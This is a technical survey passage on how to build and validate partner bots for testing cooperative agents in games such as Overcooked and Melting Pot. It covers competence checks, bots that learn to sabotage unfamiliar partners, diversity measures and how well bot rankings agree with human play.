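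The designers can show that the task is possible by finding one policy that succeeds, though failing to find one doesn't prove that the task is impossible. They could train an exploiter with a different algorithm, begin its training against weaker versions of the bots, or let several exploiters share their rewards. They could also write a policy by hand. The easiest policy to try is often an agent that trained with the bot and did well with it, since the designers already have it and can put it in the focal agent's place.

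Designers have to reason from the rules to show that a task is impossible, as when a bot in a divided kitchen never passes anything across. In very small games, such as the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, they can also calculate the best response exactly.

### Minimum competence for teammates

Ad hoc teamwork, an older protocol, builds this condition into the choice of partners. In it, an agent cooperates with teammates it has had no chance to train or agree on a plan with. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) proposed this as a formal challenge and limited the agents to "tasks to which they are all individually capable of contributing as team members".

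They define that capability through a team's score. Let A be the pool of possible teammates, let s(B, d) be the score of team B on task d, and let s_min be a minimum score. The agents in the pool are competent if

for every a in A and every task d, there is a team B ⊂ A such that a ∈ B and E[s(B, d)] ≥ s_min

The formula allows a different team for each task, but the accompanying text requires one team that reaches the minimum, s_min, on all of them. Stone and colleagues let the tester choose the value of s_min.

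To compare two agents, the tester draws a task and then a team of at least two from the pool, accepting only teams whose expected score on that task reaches s_min. The tester removes one member at random, puts the first agent in the empty place and records the team's score, then does the same with the second agent. After many repetitions, the agent with the higher total is the better teammate for that pool.

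Suppose kitchen bots P and Q average 100 points together, while P and R average 10. If the minimum score s_min is 60, the tester may use P with Q but not P with R. If a newcomer then replaces Q and the pair averages 15, the tester knows that a much better score was possible with P, because Q achieved it. Q's score provides the same evidence as a successful exploiter would, without any extra training.

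The minimum applies to the whole team, so a useless member can pass if its teammates are strong. In the cooking scenario with three bots and a random agent, the four average about 248 points, assuming everyone shares the reward for each dish. With s_min at 200, the random agent would count as competent. A tester could prevent this by also scoring the team with a motionless agent in a bot's place and requiring each bot to improve on that score.

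The protocol also assumes that all teammates share the same goal, so it doesn't apply to many Melting Pot scenarios. A bot that reaches s_min with its usual teammates may still fail in situations that only an unfamiliar partner would create.

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, apply a related filter to language models. They place each model in a small team with a scripted teammate that causes a problem, for example by withholding a fact the team needs. The model first attempts the task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it solves count towards its score. It also does the task with a well-behaved version of the scripted teammate, which is most useful for testing weak models. The weakest of the 18 models, gpt-oss-120b, solved 129 of the 240 tasks alone. It scored 64.6% with the well-behaved teammate and 19.1% with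 the troublesome one, so some of its failures came from working in a team at all.

Neither of the extra runs proves that a model can succeed with the troublesome teammate. In tasks where a teammate presses for its own share of a deal, the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the best deal for the team only 14% of the time. Those successes show that some scripts allow a good outcome. If no model succeeded at a particular task, the designers would have to check by hand whether any sequence of replies gets the scripted teammate to concede.

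## Bots that fail or sabotage when paired with strangers

A bot can score well with its training partner and still fail with the strangers it meets in a test. A kitchen bot might score 200 points with the partner it trained with and 5 with any other competent cook. It would pass a check of its events, and its score with its training partner would show that the task is possible. Melting Pot's quality control includes some unfamiliar bots, but it would reveal the problem only if one of them happened to trigger it.

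The 5 points could have several causes. The bot may pass onions over the left counter while the newcomer waits at the right. Their conventions then clash, but a newcomer that noticed could change sides. The newcomer may instead have brought the kitchen into a state that the bot never met in training, where it acts uselessly. Or the bot may have learned to sabotage the game whenever its partner is a stranger. A clash of conventions fairly tests whether a focal agent can adapt, but a bot that acts uselessly or sabotages the game gives the agent no convention to adapt to.

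### A reward that teaches sabotage

Sabotage can be a side effect of a common recipe for producing varied bots. Designers train the bots one after another and reward each new one for high returns in self-play and low returns in cross-play with the earlier ones. As Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, write it, the new bot πₙ maximises

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α × J(πₙ, π*)

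J is a pair's expected return, π* is the earlier bot that the new one does best with, and α sets how much cross-play counts. The method works as intended in Pure Coordination. If the first bot collects red, the second can collect blue, which keeps its full self-play return and reduces its cross-play return to zero.

Longer games offer a cheaper way to earn the same reward. Suppose α is 0.5 and an earlier bot earns 200 points with its own partner. With invented figures, three candidates for the next bot might compare like this:

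| Candidate | Self-play | Cross-play | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays like the earlier bot | 200 | 190 | 105 |
| Uses a different convention | 180 | 60 | 150 |
| Plays like the earlier bot but ruins the game with strangers | 195 | 0 | 195 |

To get the 195, the bot has to tell its own partner from a stranger, which it does with what Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. In their example, a cook begins by putting a plate in an odd place. Its training partner picks the plate up, and the two go on to make soup. A bot from an earlier pair never learned the signal, so it leaves the plate and keeps fetching onions, and the cook then sabotages the game.

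Training can build up this behaviour gradually. In some episodes, the bot plays with its own partner and points count in its favour. In others, it plays with an earlier bot and points count against it. At first it acts the same way in both. But if the two partners respond even slightly differently to its opening moves, the bot can learn to cook after one response and obstruct after the other. Mistaking one partner for the other loses points, so training also makes the signal more distinct. In self-play, the signal wastes only a few steps, because the bot and its own partner never leave the plate untouched, which would trigger the obstruction. Like the earlier bot, a focal agent hasn't learned the plate signal, so the bot will sabotage its game too.

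In a table of returns for every pairing of bots, a set of bots that sabotage strangers has high numbers on the diagonal, where each bot is paired with itself, and low numbers everywhere else. A set of bots with different conventions produces the same pattern. In a cooking game, the saboteurs may all carry onions along the same route and differ only in the handshakes they use to recognize their partners.

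### Mixed-play

Sarkar and colleagues tested the recipe in Balance Beam, a game simple enough to make sabotage obvious. Two players stand on a line of five places, and each must move one or two places at each of two steps. They score a point when they land on the same place and lose a little for any distance between them. A player who moves off the line ends the game with a large penalty, so no sensible convention includes that move. A perfect score is 2.0.

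The first pair trained by ordinary self-play and reached 2.0. The second pair trained with the recipe. When members of the two pairs played together, a player stepped off the line in 16% of games.

The proposed remedy, mixed-play, adds another kind of training episode. Up to a randomly chosen moment, each player's action comes at random from either the new bot or the earlier one. After that, the new bot controls both players, and it is trained only on this second part, where it is rewarded for scoring points. An untouched plate is then no longer a reliable sign that points count against the cook, because the new bot may be about to take over both players. The weight β sets how much these episodes count in training.

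| Weight on mixed-play (β) | Self-play | Cross-play with the first pair | Games with a step off the line | Return with a left-leaning player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

A designer who chose the bot with the lowest cross-play return would have picked the saboteur in the top row. That bot was also the worst partner for a hand-written player that leaned left, even though the first pair leaned right and a useful second convention would have suited left-leaning players. With the weight β at 1, the new bot started to duplicate the old one, and 24% of their games together were perfect. Designers therefore have to find the right weight by trial and error.

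In a study with 25 people, Sarkar and colleagues also compared Overcooked agents that learned from different sets of bots. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agent that learned from mixed-play bots scored 3.68 with human partners, compared with 2.48 for the agent that learned from bots made without it. This suggests that mixed-play produces better training partners, but it is only indirect evidence about whether any individual bot still sabotages its partner.

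### Counting early exits

Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, measured sabotage bot by bot in a toy task. Two particles must meet at any of four checkpoints, and the researchers added a boundary that ends the episode if a particle crosses it. They trained eight agents with each of three methods, paired each agent with the earlier agents in its set, and counted the episodes that ended early.

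| Training method | Average share of episodes ended early | Worst agent in the set |
|---|---|---|
| High self-play and low cross-play only (LIPO) | 59% | 100% |
| With mixed-play (CoMeDi) | 9% | 57% |
| With simulated self-play from cross-play states (XPM-Sim) | 1.1% | 9% |

The averages are slightly too favourable, because they include a zero for the first agent, which had no predecessors to play with. More seriously, the 9% average for mixed-play comes entirely from two agents. The first six never caused an early exit, but the seventh did in 17.5% of episodes and the eighth in 57%. A test that used the eighth as a partner would be badly compromised, so designers have to check each bot separately. With only four meeting places, the later agents may have had few new conventions left to learn, which would make sabotage the easiest remaining way to lower cross-play.

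The third method starts self-play practice from many of the states that arise in cross-play, whereas mixed-play uses one such state per episode. In this experiment, the third method simulated the practice with the task's exact equations of motion. So the result doesn't show how well the method prevents sabotage when it uses a learned world model, a network that predicts how the game will unfold.

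Early exits are also an imperfect measure of sabotage. A particle in an unfamiliar position may cross the boundary by accident, and one that sits still can prevent a meeting while staying inside the boundary. Loo and colleagues used a toy task because sabotage is hard to define in more complex games.

### Sabotage without a handshake

Mixed-play did much worse in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025). In Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen, bots trained with mixed-play scored 220 points in self-play and 2 in cross-play. Bots trained without it scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play. In cross-play, both kinds of bot stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partners could not finish a dish.

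The researchers also modified a game in which players earn points by collecting coins of the same colour. They added a square that makes both players lose 0.1 points for every step either spends on it. Players don't need to stand there to coordinate, but mixed-play bots learned to lose many points on it in cross-play.

Lauffer and colleagues explain with small games why hiding the partner's identity is not enough. In one of them, player X chooses a row, player Y chooses a column, and both receive the payoff shown:

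| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In one convention, player X chooses A and player Y chooses C, and in the other, X chooses B and Y chooses E. Each pair earns 1 in self-play and 0 when the pairs swap partners. Suppose the training reward is the sum of the two self-play returns minus the average of the two cross-play returns, which here is 2. If the first pair's Y switches from C to D, that pair's self-play return falls to 0.9, but its cross-play return with the second pair's X falls from 0 to -1. The training reward therefore rises to 2.4, even though D earns less than C whatever X does. Both players move once, at the same time, so Y can harm a stranger without first identifying it.

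Lauffer and colleagues' method, Rational Policy Gradient, requires every bot to be a best response to at least one possible partner, which rules out D. Each bot trains to earn as much as possible with an extra partner called a manipulator, which learns to play in ways that steer the bot's learning. The researchers reward the manipulators, rather than the bots, for high self-play and low cross-play scores, and discard the manipulators after training. In Cramped Room, the resulting bots earned 240 points in both self-play and cross-play. They had practised a little with one another, which probably helped, but bots from separate training runs also worked well together in some kitchens. Training is not formally guaranteed to produce bots that meet the requirement.

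Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Cramped Room has very little real diversity and that agents do badly together there only if training rewards sabotage. Another of their experiments suggests that this conclusion is too strong. They trained an adversary to lower the score of an agent that earned 240 in self-play, while keeping the adversary a best response to some partner. The pair earned 4.6. The agent relied on players circling the kitchen clockwise, but the adversary went the other way, and each waited for the other to move aside. In a cross-play table, this 4.6 would look almost the same as the saboteurs' 2.

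In the same kitchen, the world-model bots trained by Loo and colleagues served 10.23 dishes in self-play and 0.43 in cross-play. Loo and colleagues treat such a gap as evidence of diversity, but they counted early exits only in the toy task, so the gap could come from different conventions, sabotage or failure in unfamiliar states. Their mixed-play bots served 1.58 dishes in cross-play, worth about 32 points at 20 per dish, while Lauffer and colleagues found 2 points. How well mixed-play works may therefore depend on training details as well as the game.

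### Competence in the middle of a game

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) approaches the problem through the states that a bot reaches with strangers. It trains an agent by repeatedly generating partners that expose the agent's weaknesses. Each new partner earns reward for cooperative regret, the return that the partner's best response would get minus the return that the learning agent gets. Without a further condition, a partner can increase this regret by sabotaging the learning agent.

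One safeguard is to require a good return with the best response from the start of the game, much as ad hoc teamwork requires a minimum team score. But a bot can meet this requirement by cooking perfectly with its best response and doing nothing in any state that the best response avoids. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure competence in later states. For a bot b in state s, the relevant quantity is

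V(s | b, BR(b))

which is the return that the best possible partner could still earn with b from s onwards. ROTATE rewards a high average of V over the states that the bot reaches with the learner as well as those it reaches with its best response.

Wang and colleagues compared the two requirements in a five-step game. Both players earn 1 if they choose the same one of two ordinary actions and 0 if they choose different ones. If either chooses "sabotage", both lose 1 and the game ends. Play can continue in only 341 states, so the researchers could inspect the bot's policy in all of them. When they rewarded regret only from the start of the game, the bot was almost certain to sabotage in over a third of the states, while ROTATE's bots almost never did. Adding a heavily weighted requirement for competence from the start still left an average sabotage probability of 0.21, whereas the requirement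 for later states could reduce it to zero.

The evidence from larger games is weaker. In four of six tasks, adding the requirement for competence from the start narrowed the gap between the simpler method and ROTATE. Wang and colleagues conclude that the requirement was enough to reduce sabotage in these tasks, though they infer this from the learning agents' scores.

ROTATE's mathematical guarantee also concerns an average. If Λ is the total weight on competence, a partner that fully maximises the objective has an average V at least Λ/(Λ + 2) of the way from a fixed minimum to a fixed maximum, or three quarters of the way when Λ is 6. On a scale from 0 to 100, a bot could reach the required 75 with a V of 100 in three quarters of the states and 0 in the rest, so a tester should check the worst states as well as the average.

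### Is sabotage in the objective or the behaviour?

Sarkar and colleagues describe sabotage as behaviour in which a bot detects that its partner is a stranger and harms their shared score. Wang and colleagues object that the word implies intent, which they say comes from the training objective. Their example is a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that makes a safety stop for the rest of the episode if a partner comes too close. The chef might have learned this from an objective that prioritised safety or from one that rewarded it when a learner scored low. Only the second objective rewards sabotage, although the chef's behaviour is the same in both cases.

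Lauffer and colleagues also connect sabotage to the objective, but they identify it by its result, a policy that acts against the bot's own interest in the game. Their requirement and ROTATE's can give different results for the same bot. A bot may be a best response to one partner and still sabotage play in every state that this partner never visits. In the matrix game, D is never a best response for the Y player, but a Y player that chooses it would pass a competence threshold of 0.9, because a partner that chooses A earns that much with it.

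Someone deciding whether to use a finished bot has to start with its behaviour, because the bot may come without training records and the focal agent's score suffers just as much if the chef stopped for safety. Knowing the training objective then helps in deciding what to do about the bot. If training rewarded low cross-play scores, the other bots in the set need checking too, and retraining with the same reward and a new seed will probably bring the problem back. If training rewarded safety, the designers might keep the chef and add the stop to its specification.

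### Failure in unfamiliar states

A bot can also fail with strangers even when nothing in its training rewarded failure. In self-play, it practises only in the states it reaches with its partner, and these may narrow as the pair improves. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by training agents on additional states they might encounter with unknown partners. They found that failures with unfamiliar partners in the original Overcooked were largely due to poor state coverage rather than more sophisticated coordination problems.

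A new version adds random events and information that only some players can see. Even exhaustive coverage of states was not enough for good coordination in that version.

In the original game, then, a low score with strangers is weak evidence that a bot has a distinctive convention, and training on a wider range of states may be enough to fix the bot. In a game with hidden information, a bot may have practised in every state and still rely on signals that its partner can't interpret. The finding also complicates the case for mixed-play. Mixed-play both discourages handshakes and exposes a bot to more states, so a bot that improves after it may only have needed the practice.

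### Changing the partner in mid-game

A tester can distinguish some of these causes by interrupting a game that is going badly and replacing the stranger. ROTATE can make such a switch during training. It plays a bot with the learner up to a random step, then replaces the learner with the best response. Using the same switch to accept or reject test bots is an inference from these training methods, whose designers did not propose it for that purpose.

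The tester would play the bot with a stranger for, say, 200 of an episode's 400 steps, then save the state of the game and the bot's memory. From that point, the tester would run the second half several times in each of three ways: with the stranger still playing, with a best response in the stranger's place, and with a competent pair replacing both players. The competent pair is there to show what the position still allows, because the kitchen may be cluttered by then. Invented scores for the second half show how to interpret the results:

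| Stranger stays | Best response takes over | Competent pair takes over | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 115 | The conventions clash, but the bot still works with a partner that knows its habits |
| 10 | 5 | 115 | The bot is sabotaging the game or failing in an unfamiliar state |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | The position is beyond repair, so the tester should try an earlier handover |

To investigate the second row, the tester could make the stranger copy the training partner's opening moves and then play normally. If the score rises sharply, the bot may depend on a handshake. The comparison is convincing only if the kitchen is otherwise in the same state, since the copied moves could also have raised the score by keeping the bot in familiar states. Video may also help, because a bot that moves to block whichever dispenser its partner needs is more likely to be a saboteur than one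 that stands still in a corner.

Wang and colleagues ran a related check on ROTATE's own training partners. They mixed increasing amounts of random action into the best response's play, which should quickly break any handshake that depends on exact moves. They report no sign of handshake sabotage. But a best response with a little noise still tends to stay near familiar states, so having it take over from a real stranger would be a harder test.

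How informative the handover is depends on how well the best response plays after taking over. If it trained only from the start of the game, it may fail in the middle even when the bot doesn't, so it also needs practice from the handover states. In a game with hidden information, it should receive the stranger's observations from the first step so that it has a memory of the game when it takes over. The bot may also need time to react to the change of partner, so the handover shouldn't come too close to the end.

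Some bots should fail the check. Melting Pot's grim reciprocators, for example, are not supposed to cooperate again once the stranger has defected, even with a better partner in the second half. The check would also miss the Y player that chooses D, because its best response still earns 0.9.

The partners that Wang and colleagues used to evaluate ROTATE would be good candidates for a first trial. Some came from BRDiv, another method that rewards teams whose members work well together and badly with members of other teams. Wang and colleagues describe the BRDiv bots in one kitchen as "somewhat adversarial". The definition of competence for these partners covers only the return from the start of the game.

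## Choosing a set of bots that is varied and independent of the tested agents

Duplicate bots can distort a suite's averages even when every bot is sound, as the second unconditional cooperator did in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The bots may also resemble the partners that an agent trained with, in which case the agent's score is poor evidence of how it would do with unfamiliar partners.

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present a method for building a varied set of bots for games in which all players share one reward. They train many candidate bots, choose a subset whose members require different behaviour from a partner, and score each agent relative to what a good partner achieved with the same bot. They tested the method mainly in Overcooked, and also in a short football drill with three attackers.

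### Candidates from sampled rewards

Melting Pot's designers decide what each bot should do and then write a reward for it. Wang and colleagues define a whole space of rewards and draw samples from it. A bot with weights w receives

r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σⱼ wⱼ × φⱼ(s, a)

Here r is the game's ordinary reward when the players take actions a in state s, φⱼ is 1 if event j has just happened and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the weight on that event. In Overcooked, the weight on taking an onion from the dispenser can be −20, 0 or 10, and the weight on delivering a soup can be −20 or 0. Each bot has at most three non-zero event weights, which excludes the strangest combinations.

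The sum includes the ordinary reward to discourage sabotage. A bot that loses 20 points for delivering a soup itself still gains 20 when its partner delivers one, so it has a reason to help with the cooking. This incentive is weaker for some candidates because the sampling can cut the ordinary reward to a tenth of its value. A soup is then worth only 2 points to the bot, while a single unwanted event can lose it 20, so it may score best by keeping out of the way. Wang and colleagues discard any candidate that cannot complete a delivery even with its best response, but a single delivery is enough to pass.

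The method trains each bot at the same time as a partner that receives only the ordinary reward, aiming for a point where neither could gain by changing its policy alone. The partner then serves as the bot's approximate best response, so every bot comes with the kind of evidence that an exploiter provides in Melting Pot. The method produced up to 194 candidates, and the final test sets held 20 or 30 bots for each kitchen.

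### Different bots, same demands

Random sampling produces an uneven pool because many combinations of weights lead to cooks that behave in much the same way. An agent that happens to suit the most common type would get an inflated average score. The obvious remedy is to pick the bots whose own behaviour differs most.

But bots that behave differently may still need the same skill from a partner. Suppose training penalises one bot for picking up dishes and rewards another for picking up onions. Their event logs look quite different, yet a partner that fetches the dishes and serves the soup does well with both, so a set containing both bots tests that skill twice.

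Two bots can also behave identically with a given partner but have very different best responses. With a partner that always cooperates, the copying bot and the unconditional cooperator from the prisoner's dilemma make the same moves for all ten rounds. But the best response to the copying bot is to cooperate nine times and defect once, while the best response to the unconditional cooperator is to defect all ten times. A designer who compared only the bots' own behaviour might discard the more informative of the two as a duplicate.

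Wang and colleagues therefore describe each bot by what its best response does. They compared selecting bots by this description with selecting them by their own behaviour, using 176 candidates in a small ring-shaped kitchen called Coordination Ring. Sets chosen by best response had more varied best responses, as expected, since the selection maximised that variety. Their plots of behaviour in two other kitchens are better evidence, because choosing by best response also gave a wider spread of behaviour there than choosing by the bots' own event counts.

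### Measuring variety with a determinant

For each bot i, let θᵢ be a vector of the average number of times each kind of event happens when the bot plays with its best response. The similarity of two bots is the dot product of their vectors. These similarities form a matrix K, and the set's best-response diversity is the determinant of K. The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span, so it is larger when the vectors point in different directions and zero when two are identical.

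For two bots whose lists have length 1 and similarity s, the matrix has 1s on its diagonal and s elsewhere, so its determinant is 1 − s². Best responses with nothing in common have a similarity of 0 and a determinant of 1. A similarity of 0.9 gives a determinant of 0.19, and identical lists give 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copying bot and the unconditional cooperator have a determinant of 0.99, while two unconditional cooperators have a determinant of 0.

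Wang and colleagues use raw counts, however, so the lists do not have length 1. The two-bot determinant is then 1 − s² multiplied by the squared length of each list, with s now measured after scaling both lists to length 1. A busy best response has a longer list, which raises the determinant whether or not it does anything new. An invented example with two kinds of event shows how much this can matter:

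| Pair of bots | Onions and dishes taken by the two best responses | Determinant of raw counts | Determinant at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy and similar | (20, 10) and (10, 20) | 90,000 | 0.36 |
| Quiet and different | (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 10,000 | 1.00 |

On raw counts, the similar pair wins by a factor of nine.

Raw counts also let common events outweigh rare ones. A cook may take hundreds of steps in an episode but serve only a few soups, so the number of steps can dominate the similarities. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) divides each event's count by the highest count for that event among all candidates. This puts steps and soups on the same scale, but it still favours busy best responses. In the example, the busy pair would remain nine times ahead. Scaling each bot's whole list to length 1 would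 remove that advantage.

There are usually too many possible sets to try them all. Wang and colleagues draw sets at random with probability proportional to their determinants, using a determinantal point process, and keep the best set they find. The number of kinds of event counted also limits the size of the set. With ten kinds, at most ten lists can be linearly independent, so every set of eleven bots has a determinant of exactly 0, however varied it is. Wang and colleagues saw the determinant rise and then fall as they enlarged their sets, and they guess that the larger sets contained correlated bots.

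The measure detects variety only in the events that the designer chose to count, and it leaves out their order, place and timing. Two best responses that serve the same number of soups have the same counts even if they circle the kitchen in opposite directions. Yet in Cramped Room, an agent that relied on clockwise traffic scored almost nothing with a partner that went anticlockwise.

Comparing bots by their best responses is also only as reliable as those responses. If a bot has two equally good partners, chance determines which one training finds. Two copies of the same bot could then look different because their best responses learned different habits. Training several best responses for each bot would show how much of the apparent variety comes from the training seed.

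All the bots chosen in this way have finished training, so their skill may be too uniform. Wang and colleagues therefore add an earlier saved copy of each selected bot, taken from the point in training when the best response earned about half as much with it as with the finished bot. The determinant would not have chosen these copies for their pace alone, because a best response that does the same things half as often has a list pointing in the same direction.

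### Scoring an agent against the best response

A varied set contains bots that allow very different returns, so averaging the returns gives the most generous bots the most influence. Wang and colleagues replace each return with best-response proximity:

proximity = J(π, b) / J(BR(b), b)

Proximity is J(π, b) / J(BR(b), b), where J is the pair's expected return, π is the agent under test, b is the bot and BR(b) is the best response trained against that bot. A return of 60 gives a proximity of 0.75 with a bot whose best response earns 80, and 0.30 with a bot whose best response earns 200.

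Gaps of this size occur within a single kitchen. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, used ZSC-Eval's procedure to test an agent that adapts to its partner by reading records of their recent episodes together. In a kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages, the best response earned 80 with one of their ten bots and at least 200 with seven others. Two invented agents show what an average return would hide:

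| Agent | Return where the best response earns 80 | Return where it earns 200 | Average return | Average proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 150 | 105 | 0.75 |
| Y | 20 | 190 | 105 | 0.60 |

Agent Y performs almost perfectly with the generous bot and poorly with the demanding one. Its average return is the same as agent X's.

In ZSC-Eval, this way of scoring revealed a weakness that raw returns could easily have hidden. Wang, Zhang and colleagues split the test bots into a stronger and a weaker half, and the tested agents fell further short of the best response with the stronger half. Enlarging the agents' training populations also helped less with the stronger bots. The researchers think this is likely because the training methods produce too few kinds of expert partner.

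The ratio has weaknesses too. As with exploiters, a poorly trained best response inflates every agent's score. The ratio also starts from zero, so agents get credit for reward the bots would have earned without help. In the Melting Pot kitchen where three bots did nearly all the cooking, the random agent would have a proximity of 0.92, measured against the exploiter. The ratio is undefined when the best response earns nothing, which happened with three of the 55 bots in the CooT tests, and the researchers excluded those three from their proximity scores.

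Combining the scores into one figure can hide an agent's failures with unusual bots. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, making the result less sensitive to a few extreme scores. They also recommend reporting the range of the middle half. But if an agent scores 0 with four of 20 bots and 0.8 with the other 16, its interquartile mean is 0.8 and the range runs from 0.8 to 0.8, so neither figure shows the four failures. A tester who has taken care to include unusual bots should therefore publish the score with each one.

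Even a good set of bots cannot show much difference between training methods if the game requires little coordination. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, two of the most widely used Overcooked kitchens, the training methods scored about the same with the ZSC-Eval bots, and plain self-play did well. The differences were larger in kitchens that had more recipes or required players to pass items back and forth more.

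### Does the ranking match human partners?

Wang and colleagues also had people play with the agents in two kitchens and kept data from 145 participants. They ranked five training methods by the agents' results with people and compared this ranking with the rankings from three kinds of test bot. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Human proxies are bots trained on human play.

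| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval bots | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play bots | 0.70 | 0.10 |

ZSC-Eval's bots did best overall, without needing any human data. But the ranking covers only five methods, so swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation by just 0.1. Last place was also easy to predict, since plain self-play finished there with people and with every kind of bot. A test that put self-play last and ordered the other four methods at random would average a correlation of 0.50, and would reach at least 0.90 about one time in six.

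In Coordination Ring, the human proxies and the ZSC-Eval bots ranked the methods in the same order, so ZSC-Eval's lead over human proxies comes from one kitchen. The result for self-play bots in Counter Circuit is harder to attribute to chance alone, because the method that ranked first with those bots had ranked fourth with people.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a thorough understanding of the game has to write the list of events by hand, and that no list is likely to cover every situation. The sampled rewards may therefore not represent the partners that agents will eventually meet. They suggest that language models might help to write the rewards, but they did not try this.

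### Bots from the same workshop

Much research on coordination tests agents with new self-play bots made by the same method as the training partners. A new training seed is not enough to make these bots unfamiliar to the agent. Wang and colleagues compared populations made by one method and found similar behaviour despite different seeds, training settings and network designs. An agent trained with one of these populations has therefore already practised with partners similar to those in a test that uses another.

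Cross-play between finished agents has a related problem. If each research group's agent serves as a test partner for the others, an agent may be paired with partners it trained with, or even with itself. Removing those pairings leaves each agent with a different set of partners, so the comparison is still unfair.

ZSC-Eval's test bots also overlap with one of the methods it tests. Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) trains agents with bots that have much the same kind of event-based rewards as the test bots. HSP ranked first in 48% of ZSC-Eval's comparisons across kitchens and population sizes, ahead of Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) with 30%. This lead may be partly due to HSP's agents having trained with similar bots. The human results are mixed. HSP ranked first with both people and the ZSC-Eval bots in Counter Circuit, but in Coordination Ring it ranked third with people and second with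 the bots.

Yang and colleagues separate training partners from test bots more strictly. They train their agent with partners generated by a model of MEP bots, and use bots with event-based rewards only for testing. For each kitchen in Burrito, another cooking game, they choose 12 test bots from 24 candidates. The candidates come from three groups of three preferences. Training either encourages or discourages each preference, which gives eight combinations per group. For their version of Overcooked, they choose 12 test bots from 60 candidates.

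The pool of 24 makes duplicates harder to avoid, because half of the candidates have to go into the test. If they fall into only eight distinct types, any set of 12 must contain repeats.

Yang and colleagues report ordinary reward rather than best-response proximity. In one Burrito kitchen, where neither player can complete a recipe alone, all seven methods averaged between 17.6 and 25.4 points, while in the most open kitchen the best method averaged 249.0. The low scores could mean that the agents coordinate badly or that even a best response could score little more with these bots. Yang and colleagues trained a best response for every candidate bot, so publishing the best responses' returns would help show which explanation is right.

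They also tested their agent in a Melting Pot mining game with three of the suite's bots. Adding bots from another laboratory is sensible because they cannot share a training run with the tested agent, but three bots can't cover much variety.

### Checking for overlap

The agent that Wang, Chuang and colleagues tested needed a closer check because 21 of its 36 training partners had event-based rewards like those of the test bots. The researchers looked for overlap between the two groups in two ways, both in Coordination Ring.

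The researchers first paired each bot with the best responses to other bots, mixing the training and test sets. Only the original pairs earned high returns, which they take as a sign that memorising the best responses to the training partners would not be enough to pass the test. The result does rule out a simple lookup. It is weaker evidence that the bots differ, because a best response trained with only one partner may fail with a near-copy of that partner. The researchers could check this by training a second bot with the same reward and a new seed, then pairing it with the original bot's best response. If that pair also earns a low return, low returns between the training and test sets do not prove that the bots are varied.

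They then gave the training and test bots 10,000 random states and compared their probabilities for each action. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they differ. The divergence averaged 0.331 between training and test bots, and 0.298 between a random policy and the test bots. The researchers conclude that the training bots are less like the test bots than a random policy is.

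This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. A random policy gives some probability to every action, so it is never very far from any other policy, whereas two bots that each commit to a single action are as far apart as possible whenever they disagree. Suppose two such bots play a game with six actions and choose the same action in a third of all states, twice as often as by chance. Their average divergence is 0.46, and the divergence of either from a random policy is 0.45. The bots are clearly related, but the comparison makes them look unrelated. Random states may also include many that neither bot would reach in play.

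A better baseline would again be the difference between two bots trained with the same reward and differing only in their seed. If the training bots differ from the test bots by no more than that, the test is not independent.

### Choosing the set again

Wang, Chuang and colleagues also repeated part of their test with two other sets of bots, drawn at random rather than selected for diversity. They describe the agents' relative performance as stable across the three sets. The agents' average returns are below, next to the results of a separate study with 36 people in the same kitchen. The imitation agent learned by copying the best responses' actions, without any record of earlier episodes.

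| Agent | Set chosen for diversity | First random set | Second random set | Human partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 63.5 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 | 53.0 |
| Imitation | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 51.0 |

Only last place is the same on all three sets of bots. CooT comes third, second and first on the three sets, and HSP comes first on two of them and third on the other. The differences near the top are mostly small compared with the variation between training runs, so the leading agents on the first set are best treated as tied. This is a reason to report results from several sets routinely, because testing on only one set could have made either HSP or CooT the winner.

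The human results also count against the claim that bots chosen by ZSC-Eval's method predict success with people. Of the four agents, HSP scored highest with the bots chosen for diversity and lowest with people, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.40. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.90 in the same kitchen. Four agents are too few to overturn that result, particularly when three of them scored so similarly with the bots. People in the CooT study also played eight rounds in a row with each agent, which may have favoured an agent built to adapt. Still, scores with these bots evidently predict success with people less reliably than the first study suggested.

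### The cost of testing with siblings

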